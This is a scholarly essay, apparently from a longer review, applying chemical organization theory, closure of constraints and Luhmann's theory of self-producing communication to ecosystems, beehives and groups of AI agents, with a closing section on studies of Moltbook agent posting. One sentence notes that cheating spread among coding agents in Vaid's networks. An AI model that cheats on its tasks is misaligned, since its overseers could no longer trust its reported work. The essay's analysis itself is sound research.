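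Closure does not require replication, since a mule maintains itself even though it usually cannot reproduce. In the larger training loop, a successor is usually neither a copy of the old model nor a repair to it, and the old weights would work just as well if nobody trained a successor. The loop might instead maintain the ability to produce another capable model. To test this, a researcher could withdraw the human graders and fresh text for several generations, then see whether each successor could still write data and code good enough to train the next.

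## Chemical organization theory and networks of interacting agents

A group of agents could pass the RAF test and still run out of something it uses faster than it replaces. Chemical organization theory compares the amounts used and replaced. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio (2005) set out the theory in *Chemical organization theory* for systems in which new kinds of component can appear and old ones can vanish, and published a fuller version in 2007. A component can be a molecule, a decision, a product or an agent in a particular role. A reaction is any rule by which some components produce or use up others.

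A set of components is a chemical organization if it meets two conditions:

- It is closed, which means that reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set.
- It is self-maintaining, which means that all its reactions can run at rates that leave no member in net loss.

The second condition is written Sv ≥ 0. S, the stoichiometric matrix, has a row for each component and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of that component the reaction produces minus the number it uses up. The list v gives the rate of each reaction, which must be above zero if the set contains all the reaction's inputs and zero otherwise. Multiplying S by v gives each component's net rate of change, which must not be negative for any member of the set.

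Because every possible reaction has to run, a modeller can't make a set self-maintaining by switching off a reaction that drains it. Supplies from outside count as reactions without inputs, and losses count as reactions without outputs.

### A group that runs out of requesters

Consider an invented group with three components. A requester (R) is an agent that asks one question and shuts down when it gets an answer. A solver (S) answers questions, and a checked result (C) is an answer that has passed the solver's tests. At first there are two reactions:

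- r1: R + S → S + C. A solver answers a requester, which shuts down.
- r2: C → nothing. A result goes out of date.

The set of all three is closed, but it is not self-maintaining. Requesters change at a net rate of −v1, and v1 must be positive, so their number falls whatever the rates are. The requesters run out, the last results go out of date, and only idle solvers remain.

Now suppose a result can lead to a further question, so the scaffold starts a new requester. This adds a third reaction, r3: C → C + R.

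| Component | r1: answering | r2: going out of date | r3: follow-up | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesters | −1 | 0 | +1 | v3 − v1 |
| Solvers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked results | +1 | −1 | 0 | v1 − v2 |

If each reaction happens ten times an hour, every net rate is zero and the set passes.

A reaction that replaces a component may not replace enough of it. Suppose the follow-up uses up the result, so that r3 becomes C → R. To keep requesters from declining, v3 must be at least v1, but results change at a rate of v1 − v2 − v3, which is then below zero. The group replaces both components, but not enough of them. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio call such a set a semi-organization. The group would pass if each used-up result started two requesters, for example with 20 answers, 10 expiries and 10 follow-ups an hour.

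The solvers pass only because no listed reaction uses them up. If we add a reaction for solvers crashing, the set fails again unless another reaction starts new solvers. A modeller who leaves out a way that components are lost can therefore make a group look self-maintaining when it isn't.

### Possible rates and actual rates

Passing the test shows that some set of rates would keep the group going, but the actual rates may differ. Suppose each result prompts half a follow-up, on average, before it goes out of date. Eighty requesters lead to eighty results and forty new requesters, and the next round produces twenty new requesters. The group dies out even though its three components form an organization.

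A failed test is more informative. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio proved that in any steady state, the components present form an organization. Their proof covers models in which amounts change continuously and a reaction runs exactly when all its inputs are present. If the components could make something new, it would appear, and if one were lost faster than it was replaced, its amount would fall. So if the list of reactions is right, a group that fails the test can't remain in a steady state with all its current components.

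In their review *Chemical Organization Theory*, Peter and Ibrahim (2026) illustrate the role of rates with a model of HIV infection. The model has three organizations: healthy target cells alone, healthy and infected cells, and healthy and infected cells with two kinds of immune cell. Their simulation starts with healthy and infected cells. Adding one kind of immune cell leads to production of the other, which completes the largest organization. At the rates they chose, however, both kinds then die out and the infection remains.

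### Two meanings of "closed"

Closure of constraints requires the members of a closed set to help produce or maintain one another, whereas a closed set in chemical organization theory only has to produce nothing outside itself. For example, a solver with no requesters is an organization because no reaction can happen, but it has no closure of constraints.

Conversely, the website group's newsletter is outside the group's closed set of constraints, but a chemical organization that included the agents' prompts and tools would also have to include the newsletter, because the agents produce it.

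*Autocatalytic sets and chemical organizations* (Hordijk, Steel and Dittrich, 2018) describes RAF sets and organizations as related but somewhat different ways to formalize a self-sustaining network. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) had already made part of the relation exact. If a set of reactions can build all its inputs from food, as every RAF set can, then the food and everything the reactions make form an organization, provided we count only those reactions and the supply of food. Rates that satisfy the matrix condition always exist, because the early reactions can run fast enough to supply the later ones.

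The reverse does not hold. Steel and colleagues give an example with three food molecules, f1, f2 and f3:

- f1 + p3 → p1 + p4
- f2 + p1 → p2
- f3 + p2 → p3

When its reactions run at equal rates, the cycle replaces all the p1, p2 and p3 that it uses and accumulates p4, so the molecules form an organization. But the cycle can't start from food alone, because each reaction needs a product of another. Likewise, someone has to supply the group of requesters and solvers with a solver and either a requester or a result before its loop can start.

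Unlike RAF sets, organizations don't need catalysts. Steel and Hordijk (2018), in *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*, say that the closest equivalent to an organization is a closed RAF set, which includes every reaction whose inputs and catalyst it can supply. Organizations and closed RAF sets are still not quite the same.

A computer can quickly check whether a given set is an organization, but finding the organizations in a large network is much harder than finding its largest RAF set. According to Veloz and Bassi (2026), in *Synergy and Complementarity*, researchers could analyse early models of *E. coli* metabolism, which had about 600 reactions, but cannot yet analyse current models, which have more than 2,400. They propose to reduce the search by combining smaller sets only when the sets together make a new reaction possible or when one produces what another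 needs. For a group with a dozen agent roles, a computer could try all 4,096 combinations.

### A political system without elections

In *Chemical Organizations in a Toy Model of the Political System*, Dittrich and Winter used the theory to model politics, drawing on Luhmann's idea that political decisions are a kind of communication. Their model has 13 types of decision and 20 rules. One rule is that party members decide on a party programme. Decisions lose influence over time, but producing another decision does not use them up. In this simpler kind of network, a set is self-maintaining if its own members can produce every member.

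Of the 8,192 possible combinations of decisions, only ten are organizations. The smallest non-empty organization has six members: high offices, lower offices, draft laws, public opinion, political conflicts and the use of physical force. Public opinion and political conflicts produce each other, and either can generate the other four members. This organization includes physical force but no actual laws, which the researchers suggest may be a reason to revise the model.

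No organization contains elections, because the model has no rule that produces them. If we added a rule that laws lead to elections, all 13 types of decision would form an organization. Dittrich and Winter say that they have not validated the model and that it supports no conclusions about real politics.

Tomas Veloz and colleagues used reaction networks to model cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the players' decisions and the outcomes as components. In each round of this game, both players are tempted to betray each other, although they would do better by cooperating. The researchers derived how tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, performs against players who always betray. The results depend on assumptions about how well players remember and recognise one another, and the researchers did not test them against real people's behaviour.

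### Why a flame passes

A flame passes the test under a simple description. Fuel and oxygen flow in, they combine in the presence of heat to release more heat, and some heat escapes. At suitable rates, nothing is used up or lost faster than it is replaced. The test therefore doesn't distinguish flames from cells, and it is easier to pass than closure of constraints.

Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks*, accept that flames and convection cells are self-maintaining. They distinguish living things by their resilience, which is the ability to withstand a wide range of disturbances. They list three general ways for a network to become more resilient:

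- Negative feedback counteracts a change, for example by making more of something when it becomes scarce.
- Buffering keeps reserves.
- Degeneracy provides more than one way to produce the same thing.

The group of requesters and solvers could use all three by starting extra solvers when questions pile up, keeping spare solvers in reserve, and having two separate ways of starting new ones. But resilience comes in degrees, so this approach gives no sharp line between a flame and an organism.

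In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) use chemical organization theory to explain how goal-directed systems might arise from chemical reactions. They prefer it to autocatalytic sets, which they consider too unstable and too dependent on their surroundings.

In related simulations, researchers let random networks settle into organizations and then disturbed them repeatedly. The networks kept moving among several organizations that shared most of their members, rather than settling into one especially robust organization. In another model, a farm could keep going without chickens and eggs. The networks and the farm were both invented, so these results show what the theory implies but do not test it against data.

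### Who writes the reactions?

The theory's main weakness is that someone has to choose the components and reactions before applying it. Dittrich and Winter (2005) faced this problem even with real data in *Reaction Networks as a Formal Mechanism to Explain Social Phenomena*. They used a table of purchases among 138 British product groups in 1995. The table shows how much each industry spent on each input, but not which inputs it needed.

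They considered two ways to turn the table into reactions. The first requires every major input, so meat processing can't happen without fish and fruit processing. The second requires only one of them, so oils and fats alone can produce meat. They chose the first because the second would let almost everything produce almost everything else. They also ignored any input below 6 per cent of an industry's total, so a product with a hundred equal inputs would seem to need none.

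The resulting network had several thousand organizations. One contained 80 products, including forestry but not agriculture. Without forestry, only three products would remain, because forestry supplies the wood for paper, paper is used in printing, and much of the set depends on printing. Dittrich and Winter call the network unrealistic and recommend studying how the threshold affects the results.

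With AI agents, whether a set is closed can depend on what we count as a component. A group that keeps inventing tools is never closed if we count each new tool as a new component, but it can be closed if we count all tools as one component.

The choice of reactions matters even more for self-maintenance, because in this theory supplies from outside count like any other reaction. Suppose customers send all the requesters and checked results never prompt any. We could write this as "nothing → R", and the set would still pass. If a technician replaces crashed solvers, we could likewise write that as "nothing → S". A group that people rebuild every day can then pass as easily as one that rebuilds itself. To avoid this, we could forbid outside supplies of any component that the group is supposed to maintain.

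Dittrich and Winter suggested in 2005 that these techniques could help people build and analyse multi-agent systems. The applications that Peter and Ibrahim name in introducing their 2026 review include atmospheric chemistry, viruses and gene regulation, but not groups of language-model agents. Veloz and Bassi don't include such groups in their list of fields either.

Modelling such groups could take less guesswork than the British model did, because their software can log every time an agent starts another agent, uses a result or deletes a file. Researchers could derive many of the reactions from these logs and measure their rates. They would still need experiments to find out which inputs were necessary, since a log shows that an agent read a file but not whether it needed to.

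## Ecosystems, insect colonies and multicellular bodies

A pond, a beehive and a dog all contain living things that depend on one another, but most people would call only the dog an individual. Montévil and Mossio hold that closure of constraints is necessary but not sufficient for being an organism, so a collective could maintain itself without being an individual.

### A plant full of water

Many bromeliads, relatives of the pineapple, have overlapping leaves that form a tank. Rain and dead leaves collect there, small animals live on the debris, and the plant absorbs the nutrients they help release. In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani used a bromeliad ecosystem to argue that ecosystems can have closure of constraints. On their account, matter and energy flow through the ecosystem, and the organisms are constraints because they channel the flow. A species has an ecological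 function if it has a specific effect on this flow and belongs to a closed set of constraints.

Field studies have found some of the dependences this would need. Bromeliads take up more nitrogen when more species of invertebrates live in their tanks. Predators help too, by eating some of the debris-feeding insects that would otherwise grow up and fly away with the nitrogen in their bodies.

Nonliving things could also be members of a closed set. In some forests of Europe and Asia, pines shed their dead lower branches, so fires usually stay near the ground. These fires probably kill young spruces that would otherwise grow tall enough to carry flames into the treetops. The recurring pattern of fires could therefore belong to a larger closed set, although a single flame does not have closure.

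As in the apple orchard, Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence is hard to meet, because the plant still has to absorb the nutrients and build its leaves from them. The ecosystem also seems to split into organisms that each have their own closure. It could avoid this split only if its constraints were something other than individual organisms, such as whole populations.

### Do ecologists have the evidence?

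Odenbaugh, in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, objects that ecosystem ecologists rarely provide evidence of closure. He prefers to define a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the ecosystem. By that definition, lightning can have a function because it helps turn nitrogen into a form plants can use, even though no ecosystem maintains lightning.

This objection shows only that ecologists can do most of their work without establishing closure, so ecosystems may still have it. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a particular ecosystem maintains itself. A diagram of who eats whom is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the species sustain one another. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) continues the dispute by arguing that a description of functions is adequate if it improves our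 understanding of the phenomenon. By that standard, ecologists could use both definitions for different purposes.

The philosopher Christopher Lean argues that closure is rare in ecosystems because species keep moving in and out. He expects to find it mainly in small systems with a few populations living close together. Defenders of ecosystem closure reply that species can arrive by chance and still come to depend on one another. Montévil and Mossio also allow a living system to gain and lose functions while keeping its closure, so turnover alone does not rule closure out.

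Peck and Heiss (2021), in *Can constraint closure provide a generalized understanding of community dynamics in ecosystems?*, explored constraint closure with a simulation. Each agent stands for a species, and each grid cell stands for a niche. A species' probability of extinction is the difference between the niche it prefers and the one it occupies.

Peck and Heiss simulated a community in which they could switch six processes on or off. Four come from the ecologist Mark Vellend: selection, random drift, dispersal and the formation of new species. They added mutualism, in which species help each other, and sudden disturbances such as wildfires. They treated all six as constraints on the flow of species through the community and ran each of the 64 combinations for 500 time steps, with 2,000 random choices of the other settings.

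Species were least likely, on average, to go extinct when all six processes were switched on. With three processes on, niches had the highest evenness (a measure of how uniform each niche was) and the fewest different functional groups. Peck and Heiss connect this to the theory, which they take to require at least three constraints for closure.

The match with the number three is weak evidence. Montévil and Mossio's definition requires only two constraints, and the result for three is an average over 20 combinations. The peak and the low point are probably the same finding, because both measures come from counting the functional groups in a niche.

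A more basic problem is that none of the six processes produces or maintains another. The researchers' program supplies them all, so they are external constraints by the definition. The simulation shows that adding processes can make a community more stable, but not that closure is the reason. Peck and Heiss call the model a starting point and not "a knockdown argument".

Even good evidence of closure would not show that an ecosystem is an individual. Supporters of ecological closure point out that ecosystems are usually less cohesive than organisms and lack their ability to regulate themselves and act as a unit. In *The Organizational Approach of Ecological Systems*, Nunes-Neto, El-Hani and Lefèvre list the individuality of ecosystems among the topics they are still developing. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* applies the theory on a larger scale, to the planet's chemical cycles,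 so if closure were enough for individuality, the Earth might be an individual too.

### What a body has that a chain of cells lacks

A collective has second-order autonomy when both the whole and its parts maintain themselves, as an animal's body and cells do. In *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms among other multicellular systems*, Arnellos, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2013) looked for second-order autonomy in three groups of genetically identical cells.

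The bacterium *Nostoc punctiforme* grows in chains of cells, most of which live by photosynthesis. When nitrogen runs short, about 8 per cent of the cells become specialists that capture nitrogen from the air. The two types of cell feed each other. A developing specialist releases a substance that stops its neighbours from changing, which spaces the specialists out along the chain.

*Volvox carteri* is a ball-shaped alga with about 2,000 swimming cells and 16 reproductive ones. Cells less than 8 micrometres across at the end of a series of divisions become swimmers, and larger cells become reproductive. A cell's size determines its type without a signal from other cells.

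In a sea urchin embryo, cells continually signal one another, and these signals determine what each cell becomes. Some signals make cells produce more signals, which direct the development of other cells. In about three days, the embryo becomes a free-swimming larva with five main tissues.

Arnellos and colleagues conclude that only the sea urchin is an autonomous whole. Besides cells that maintain themselves, they require three things:

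- The collective produces signals that control what its cells become.
- The signals work in different combinations, and some lead to further signals.
- The signals operate separately from each cell's own upkeep, so they can vary without disrupting it.

*Nostoc* has only one signal of this kind, and *Volvox* has none. In *Nostoc*, cell specialisation remains tied to cell growth and division. Cells cooperate in both, but neither collective controls its own development.

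Biologists who use other criteria would disagree. Some emphasise the division between reproductive cells and other cells, which *Volvox* has. Arnellos and colleagues' criteria are better for testing whether a whole builds itself, but they are hard to meet for anything that does not develop as an animal does.

In *Multicellular agency*, Arnellos and Moreno (2015) compare bacterial swarms, colonies, plants and simple animals. They argue that an action belongs to the whole only if the way the collective acts is closely tied to the way it builds itself, so bacteria can move together without being one agent.

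### Who controls a beehive?

The biologist William Morton Wheeler described an ant colony as an organism in 1911 and later called such colonies superorganisms. Most researchers now use the word for colonies that natural selection favours or eliminates as units. This definition does not explain how a colony holds together from day to day.

The usual explanation for order in insect colonies is self-organization, in which each insect responds to its immediate surroundings and order appears without central control. In one experiment, robots following a few simple rules sorted two types of frisbee, though none had a plan for the result. Some *Pheidole* ants regulate their number of soldiers in a similar way. Soldiers give off a substance that stops larvae from becoming soldiers, so when there are too few soldiers, more larvae become soldiers.

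In *Revising the Superorganism*, Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019) argue that honeybee colonies also have hierarchical control. A worker usually nurses larvae until she is about 11 days old, does other jobs in the nest until about day 18, and then forages. A hormone drives these changes. Foragers delay younger bees' switch to foraging by passing them a chemical along with the nectar. This is a simple feedback loop, much like the one in *Pheidole*.

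Chemicals from the queen and the larvae also affect the timing. Canciani and colleagues call these second-order signals because they regulate the workers' development from outside the workforce. When a colony splits, the queen leaves with many of the workers, and no new workers emerge in the new nest for at least three weeks. Older bees, even former foragers, can go back to nursing and regrow the glands they need for it. Canciani and colleagues suggest that signals from the queen and larvae make this possible.

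The colony also transforms its members. Any fertilised egg can become a queen or a worker. Nest workers build large wax cells for future queens, and nurses feed royal jelly to the larvae in those cells. The jelly changes the activity of the larvae's genes. Neither the queen nor the workers can survive outside a colony.

A defender of self-organization could reply that the larvae's signals are also part of a feedback loop, because the number of larvae depends on the nurses who feed them. This loop may just be longer and slower than the one between foragers and younger bees. Canciani and colleagues base their distinction partly on differences in time scale, which come in degrees. Their explanation of why old bees return to nursing is also a suggestion, not an experimental result.

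Their comparison with the common wasp is more convincing. When a wasp queen dies, foraging almost stops and the wasps begin to eat one another. Honeybees that lose their queen enlarge the cells of some larvae, feed them royal jelly and keep foraging while they raise a replacement. This shows that control in a honeybee colony is widely shared, but it does not quite show that control is hierarchical.

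Canciani and colleagues do not test for closure of constraints, but a hive seems to come closer to it than a bromeliad tank does. Workers build the comb, the size of a comb cell limits the growth of the larva inside it, and most larvae become workers. The cell limits growth directly rather than through digestion, so the comb and the workforce could depend directly on each other.

### Counting dependences by region

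If two organisms depend directly on each other, Montévil and Mossio's rule about maximal systems implies that the pair has closure but neither organism does on its own. They see this as a serious problem, because organisms often depend on one another. One of their solutions is to measure closure by degree.

K(V) is the number of dependences inside a region of space V that belong to the larger closed system. We start with a small region inside one cell and let it grow. K rises quickly as the region takes in more of the cell, then levels off once it contains the whole cell. This sharp drop in the rate of increase marks a boundary. K rises again when the region reaches a second cell.

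Montévil and Mossio also sort the dependences by their spatial size, l, so that K(V) is the sum of K(V, l) over all values of l. In their example of two cells that rely on each other, the functions the cells share appear at a larger scale than those inside each cell. The method can therefore detect both the two individuals and the partnership between them.

They call the increase in K the tendency to closure. They expect it to be higher for an amoeba-like single cell than for a cell in an animal's body, and lower for a film of bacteria than for one bacterium. They have not measured K in a real organism, so these are conjectures.

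In 2007 Jens Olesen and colleagues applied a similar idea to data from 51 real networks of plants and pollinators, with almost 10,000 species in total. They looked for modules, which are groups of species with more links to each other than to the rest of the network. They found a clear modular structure in 29 networks, including every network with more than 150 species. But a link in these networks means that an animal visits a flower, which is weaker than one species maintaining the other. Ecologists can therefore use modules to decide where to look for closure, but they need other evidence to establish whether it is there.

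The location of software agents is not useful, because two agents on the same server may have nothing to do with each other. We could count dependences within groups of agents instead. Suppose two teams, A and B, have four agents each, and each agent maintains one tool for every other member of its team. That makes 12 dependences per team. The first agent in A and the last in B also maintain a tool for each other, which adds two more. The table shows how many dependences each new agent adds.

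| Order in which we add the agents | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of team A, then all of team B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One from each team in turn | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If we add one team at a time, the drop to zero at the fifth agent shows us the boundary, but there is no drop if we alternate between teams. Montévil and Mossio avoid this problem by assuming that we roughly know where the cells are before we start. We often don't know this for groups of agents, so it would be safer to search the whole network for modules, as Olesen and colleagues did.

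### When one part is too small to matter

Montévil and Mossio's other solution applies when a collective has many members. A single cell usually has a negligible effect on the body, so it fails the condition that a constraint must make a difference. It may also lack the property that acts as the constraint. For example, a blood vessel channels blood because it is a tube, and many cells are needed to form a tube.

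The members of the body's closed set are therefore tissues and organs, not individual cells. Each cell has its own closure, nested inside the body's but separate from it. Montévil and Mossio propose that closures related in this way form different levels of organization. They expect biologists to find only a few such levels and mention ecosystems as a possible example.

A hive could have closure of its own if we treat its comb and its groups of workers as the constraints. For example, the nurses together feed all the larvae, though one nurse makes little difference. With these constraints, we cannot split the hive into closed sets just by separating the bees. The queen is an exception because she is both an organism and, by herself, a constraint on the colony, since her chemicals affect the whole workforce.

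Small ecosystems are harder to test. A bromeliad tank may contain so few predators that each one matters, and then the ecosystem's closure is not clearly separate from that of its members. The approach works best for large populations, but Lean thinks closure is most likely in small ones.

### Could a group of agents be a body?

None of these researchers discusses AI agents, so what follows is an application of their criteria to them. A body needs parts that already maintain themselves and a collective that controls what the parts become.

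Groups of agents can achieve some of that control quite easily. One model can be a planner or a tester depending on its prompt, much as one egg can become a queen or a worker depending on its food. Agents that share weights are as suitable for this as the cells of a sea urchin, which share their genes. In the invented group that maintains a website, the planner already writes each subagent's prompt, which determines what that subagent does.

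But those subagents do not maintain themselves. They use tools and prompts that other agents made, and they leave only a report. If the website group has closure, its parts are files and tools, which makes it more like a single cell than a multicellular body.

The six agents in the OpenLife experiment are better candidates for self-maintaining parts, because each rewrote its own files. But their shared protocol for moving an agent off a failed server would help keep members running without controlling what they became. The researchers had more influence over that, through the prompts. OpenLife therefore looks more like six separate agents that help each other than a single organism.

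Vaid's networks of coding agents fit the self-organization account better, because cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour and no collective mechanism assigned agents to roles. A group can therefore develop a pattern of behaviour without becoming a higher-level individual.

### Could it be an ecosystem?

The ecosystem template is easier to meet because its members do not have to maintain themselves, as the forest fires show, and nothing has to control their development. Individual agents could join or leave as long as the roles they filled kept maintaining one another.

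A group of agents could act as a constraint even if each member's effect were negligible. This could happen in large populations, such as the commercial agents on iLands or the members of Moltbook, a social network for agents. But size does not make groups depend on one another, and the known facts about iLands do not show that one group of its agents maintains tools or files that another group needs.

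The Red Queen Gödel Machine has clearer roles. Its reviewers and coding agents influence each other, much as two species can shape each other's evolution, but the search still relies on a fixed program and human-labelled data. On present evidence, this system fits the ecosystem template best, though only partly, and no real population of agents fits the body template.

To test whether agents form an ecosystem, a researcher would have to remove a whole role instead of one agent. For example, they could stop every agent that repairs tools, keep human technicians from stepping in, and wait for the websites the tools work with to change. If the other agents' prompts and notes then became outdated, the upkeep of those prompts and notes would depend on the missing role. The researcher would have to repeat the test for the other roles, because closure requires the roles to depend on each other in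 a loop.

The remaining agents might also take over the missing job, since they could all run on the same model. This would resemble old bees returning to nursing and raise the same question about control. To test this, the researcher could block all messages that assign roles but let the agents see that the tools were broken. If the agents still changed jobs, self-organization would be enough to explain the change. If they changed jobs only when the messages got through, that would be evidence of control by the group, unless the messages came from one planner whose loss would stop the job changes.

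A body would also need agents that maintain themselves. To test this, a researcher could isolate an agent, give it its usual computing power and information, and see whether it kept its own prompt and tools working as its surroundings changed. Cutting the agent off completely would be unfair, because most of an animal's cells would also die that way, even though biologists can grow them in a dish with nutrients.

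Finally, the researcher could check whether the group had transformed its members by comparing an agent that had spent months in it with a fresh copy of the same model in the same job. Any difference would probably be easier to undo than in bees, because an operator can turn a tester into a planner by replacing one file, while an adult worker bee cannot become a queen. If the group controls its members' roles, it should restore the original file.

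## Luhmann's theory of self-producing communication

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) held that a society consists of communications rather than people. People think and speak, but on his theory their minds and bodies belong to society's surroundings. From the 1980s he described societies as autopoietic, borrowing Maturana and Varela's word for living cells. If he was right, a test of whether a group of AI agents maintains itself should examine the messages rather than the agents.

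### What a communication consists of

For Luhmann, every communication joins information, utterance and understanding. Suppose someone at a meeting says that the room is cold. The information is that the room is cold and not warm. The utterance is the speaker's choice to mention it, at that moment and in those words. Understanding happens when a listener distinguishes the information from the utterance, for example by taking the remark as a hint to close the window. A wrong guess still counts as understanding, because the speaker can correct it. If nobody hears the remark, no communication has occurred.

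In *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, Baecker describes a communication as an event that combines these three elements for a moment and then disappears. Another communication has to connect to it, or the social system ends. An offer to shut the window keeps the meeting going and also shows how the listener understood the remark.

Luhmann called such a system closed because only communication can continue communication. If a participant thinks a meeting is dull, that thought is not part of the meeting until the participant expresses it. Society still needs minds, and Luhmann called the link between the two structural coupling. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, explain that language lets thoughts and communication influence each other without carrying meaning from one to the other.

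This kind of closure resembles the closure of processes in a candle flame more than it resembles closure of constraints. Luhmann's system contains one type of operation, and each operation must lead to another, but later ones don't have to restore earlier ones. A conversation does not meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure merely because it continues, since the tenth remark does nothing to maintain the first. A committee comes closer to meeting it if its rules shape how members write the minutes and members consult old minutes when they revise the rules. The rules and the minutes then help produce each other, much as the website group's memory file and its planner's prompt do.

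### Do communications produce anything?

Maturana objected that molecules produce other molecules by themselves, whereas one communication leads to another only with the help of people. The systems theorist John Mingers made a similar criticism. A remark may prompt a reply or limit which replies would make sense, but a person has to produce the reply.

Luhmann never denied that society needs people. He used "production" to mean that a system controls only some of the causes of an effect. Similarly, a cell doesn't make the atoms it uses. On this view, a question helps produce its answer by limiting what could count as one, even though it doesn't cause the physical movements of speech.

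Montévil and Mossio don't discuss Luhmann, but their definition of a constraint gives his answer some support. A question can make some replies much more likely than others, and replying does not use it up. However, a spoken question is over before the reply begins. The listener's memory of the question, or a written copy, is what stays fixed while the reply takes shape. Communication can have the causal role that Luhmann gave it, but only if we include the memories and documents that he left outside society.

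Critics also dispute whether a concept made for molecules can apply to meaning. The glossary entry credited to Varela allows that a corporation might be autopoietic, but in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) he argued for keeping the word for systems that produce their components within a physical boundary, and proposed organizational closure as the broader idea. Mingers doubted that a society has anything like a cell membrane. Luhmann answered that life, minds and societies are different kinds of self-production, and that a society's boundary is the difference between what is communication and what is not.

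That answer is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every communication is inside society by definition, it is hard to imagine finding a society that isn't closed. Loet Leydesdorff, a Dutch researcher who defended the idea of self-organizing communication, tried to make self-organization measurable. In studies of scientific publishing, he tested whether treating a group of countries or journals as a whole predicted its next state better than forecasting each member separately. A positive result suggests that the group behaves as one system. It is weaker evidence that the group produces itself, since the state of a simulated convection current also predicts its future very well.

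### Where language models fit

Zönnchen and colleagues conclude that minds think, society communicates and language models compute. They call a data centre or a neural network allopoietic, which means that others build it and it cannot reproduce its own components. They consider the objection that programs already help build other programs, but reply that human developers write the software and give it meaning. In a footnote, they set aside the case of models that write code, which matters more now that models write some of one another's training code.

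Some theorists have described technology as a closed and possibly autopoietic system. Zönnchen and colleagues regard this as a metaphor, because these theorists do not show how technology could distinguish itself from its surroundings within its own operations, an ability Luhmann called re-entry. A language model can comment on its earlier text, but only after something feeds that text back to it as input.

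However, re-entry is too strict a test of self-production. Zönnchen and colleagues themselves point out that an immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so. The body still produces its own cells. Models' lack of re-entry may show that they do not make sense of anything, as Luhmann uses the phrase, but an argument that they do not produce themselves has to rest on who makes their components.

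The sociologist Elena Esposito uses the term "artificial communication" for exchanges in which an algorithm acts as a partner without understanding anything. The user experiences the reply as coming from another point of view because it is informative and not fully predictable. According to Zönnchen and colleagues, the algorithm reorganizes patterns from text society has already produced, somewhat like a card index. Luhmann kept an enormous one and wrote an essay about communicating with it.

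Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on Esposito's account of how a machine's words can enter communication. Fenoglio argues that the account doesn't explain why some of those words count as correct or who is responsible for them, and that only people can make them count as correct and take responsibility for them.

Baecker is more open to computers as participants and sets out what they would need. A participant must be able to compare a message with others that might have come instead, and Baecker thinks anything that can do statistics and revise its expectations can do this. Language models easily meet this requirement. Participants must also be aware of one another and be affected by their own messages. Correcting errors that others point out, as coding agents often do, is one sign of mutual awareness. But Baecker also writes that a social system falters without a consciousness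 to address, so it is unclear whether computers could communicate with no people involved.

In Luhmann's theory, organizations reproduce themselves through decisions, guided by rules and goals that he called decision programmes. Roth and Lien (2026), in *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes*, suggest that a model can be such a programme if the organization keeps using the model's outputs in further decisions. On this view, the organization reproduces itself, and the model helps shape how it does so.

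To illustrate how such programmes might interact, Roth and Lien present an argument between ChatGPT and Gemini about a poem written in computer code. The program in the poem creates something called "love", has no way to handle it, and crashes. Gemini interpreted the crash as a sacrifice, ChatGPT interpreted it as a simple inability to survive, and they still disagreed after further discussion. Roth and Lien relayed every message by hand and chose which ones to pass on, so the exchange cannot show whether the models would have continued it without them. They leave open whether exchanges between programmes are communication at all.

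### Who understands when agents answer only agents?

Fenoglio holds that a model's message has no standing until a person takes it up. Models could not change this by behaving better, because standing depends on a place in a practice whose members hold one another to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

By Baecker's criteria, an agent's reply might complete a communication if it showed how the agent had interpreted the message. We can't observe understanding directly in people either, and usually infer it from what they say next. We can therefore check whether agents' replies connect to earlier messages and lead to further ones without settling whether agents understand.

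Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, offers a large test. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how this impression was discredited. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

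*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. A scheduler in the OpenClaw platform, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent at regular intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It looks at recent posts, may comment on one, may write one of its own, and stops until the next heartbeat.

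### Telling people from timers

Li, at Tsinghua University, used this schedule to estimate how much of the posting came from people. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts after gaps of ten minutes, two days and an hour scores about 1.4. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

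Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The first figure may be too low. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts at random with probability p each time, its expected score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its wakings would therefore score about 0.7 and fall outside the autonomous group, even if no person ever prompted it. An outage partway through an agent's record would also make regular posting look irregular.

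Li used a shutdown in early February to check the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-run agents came back first.

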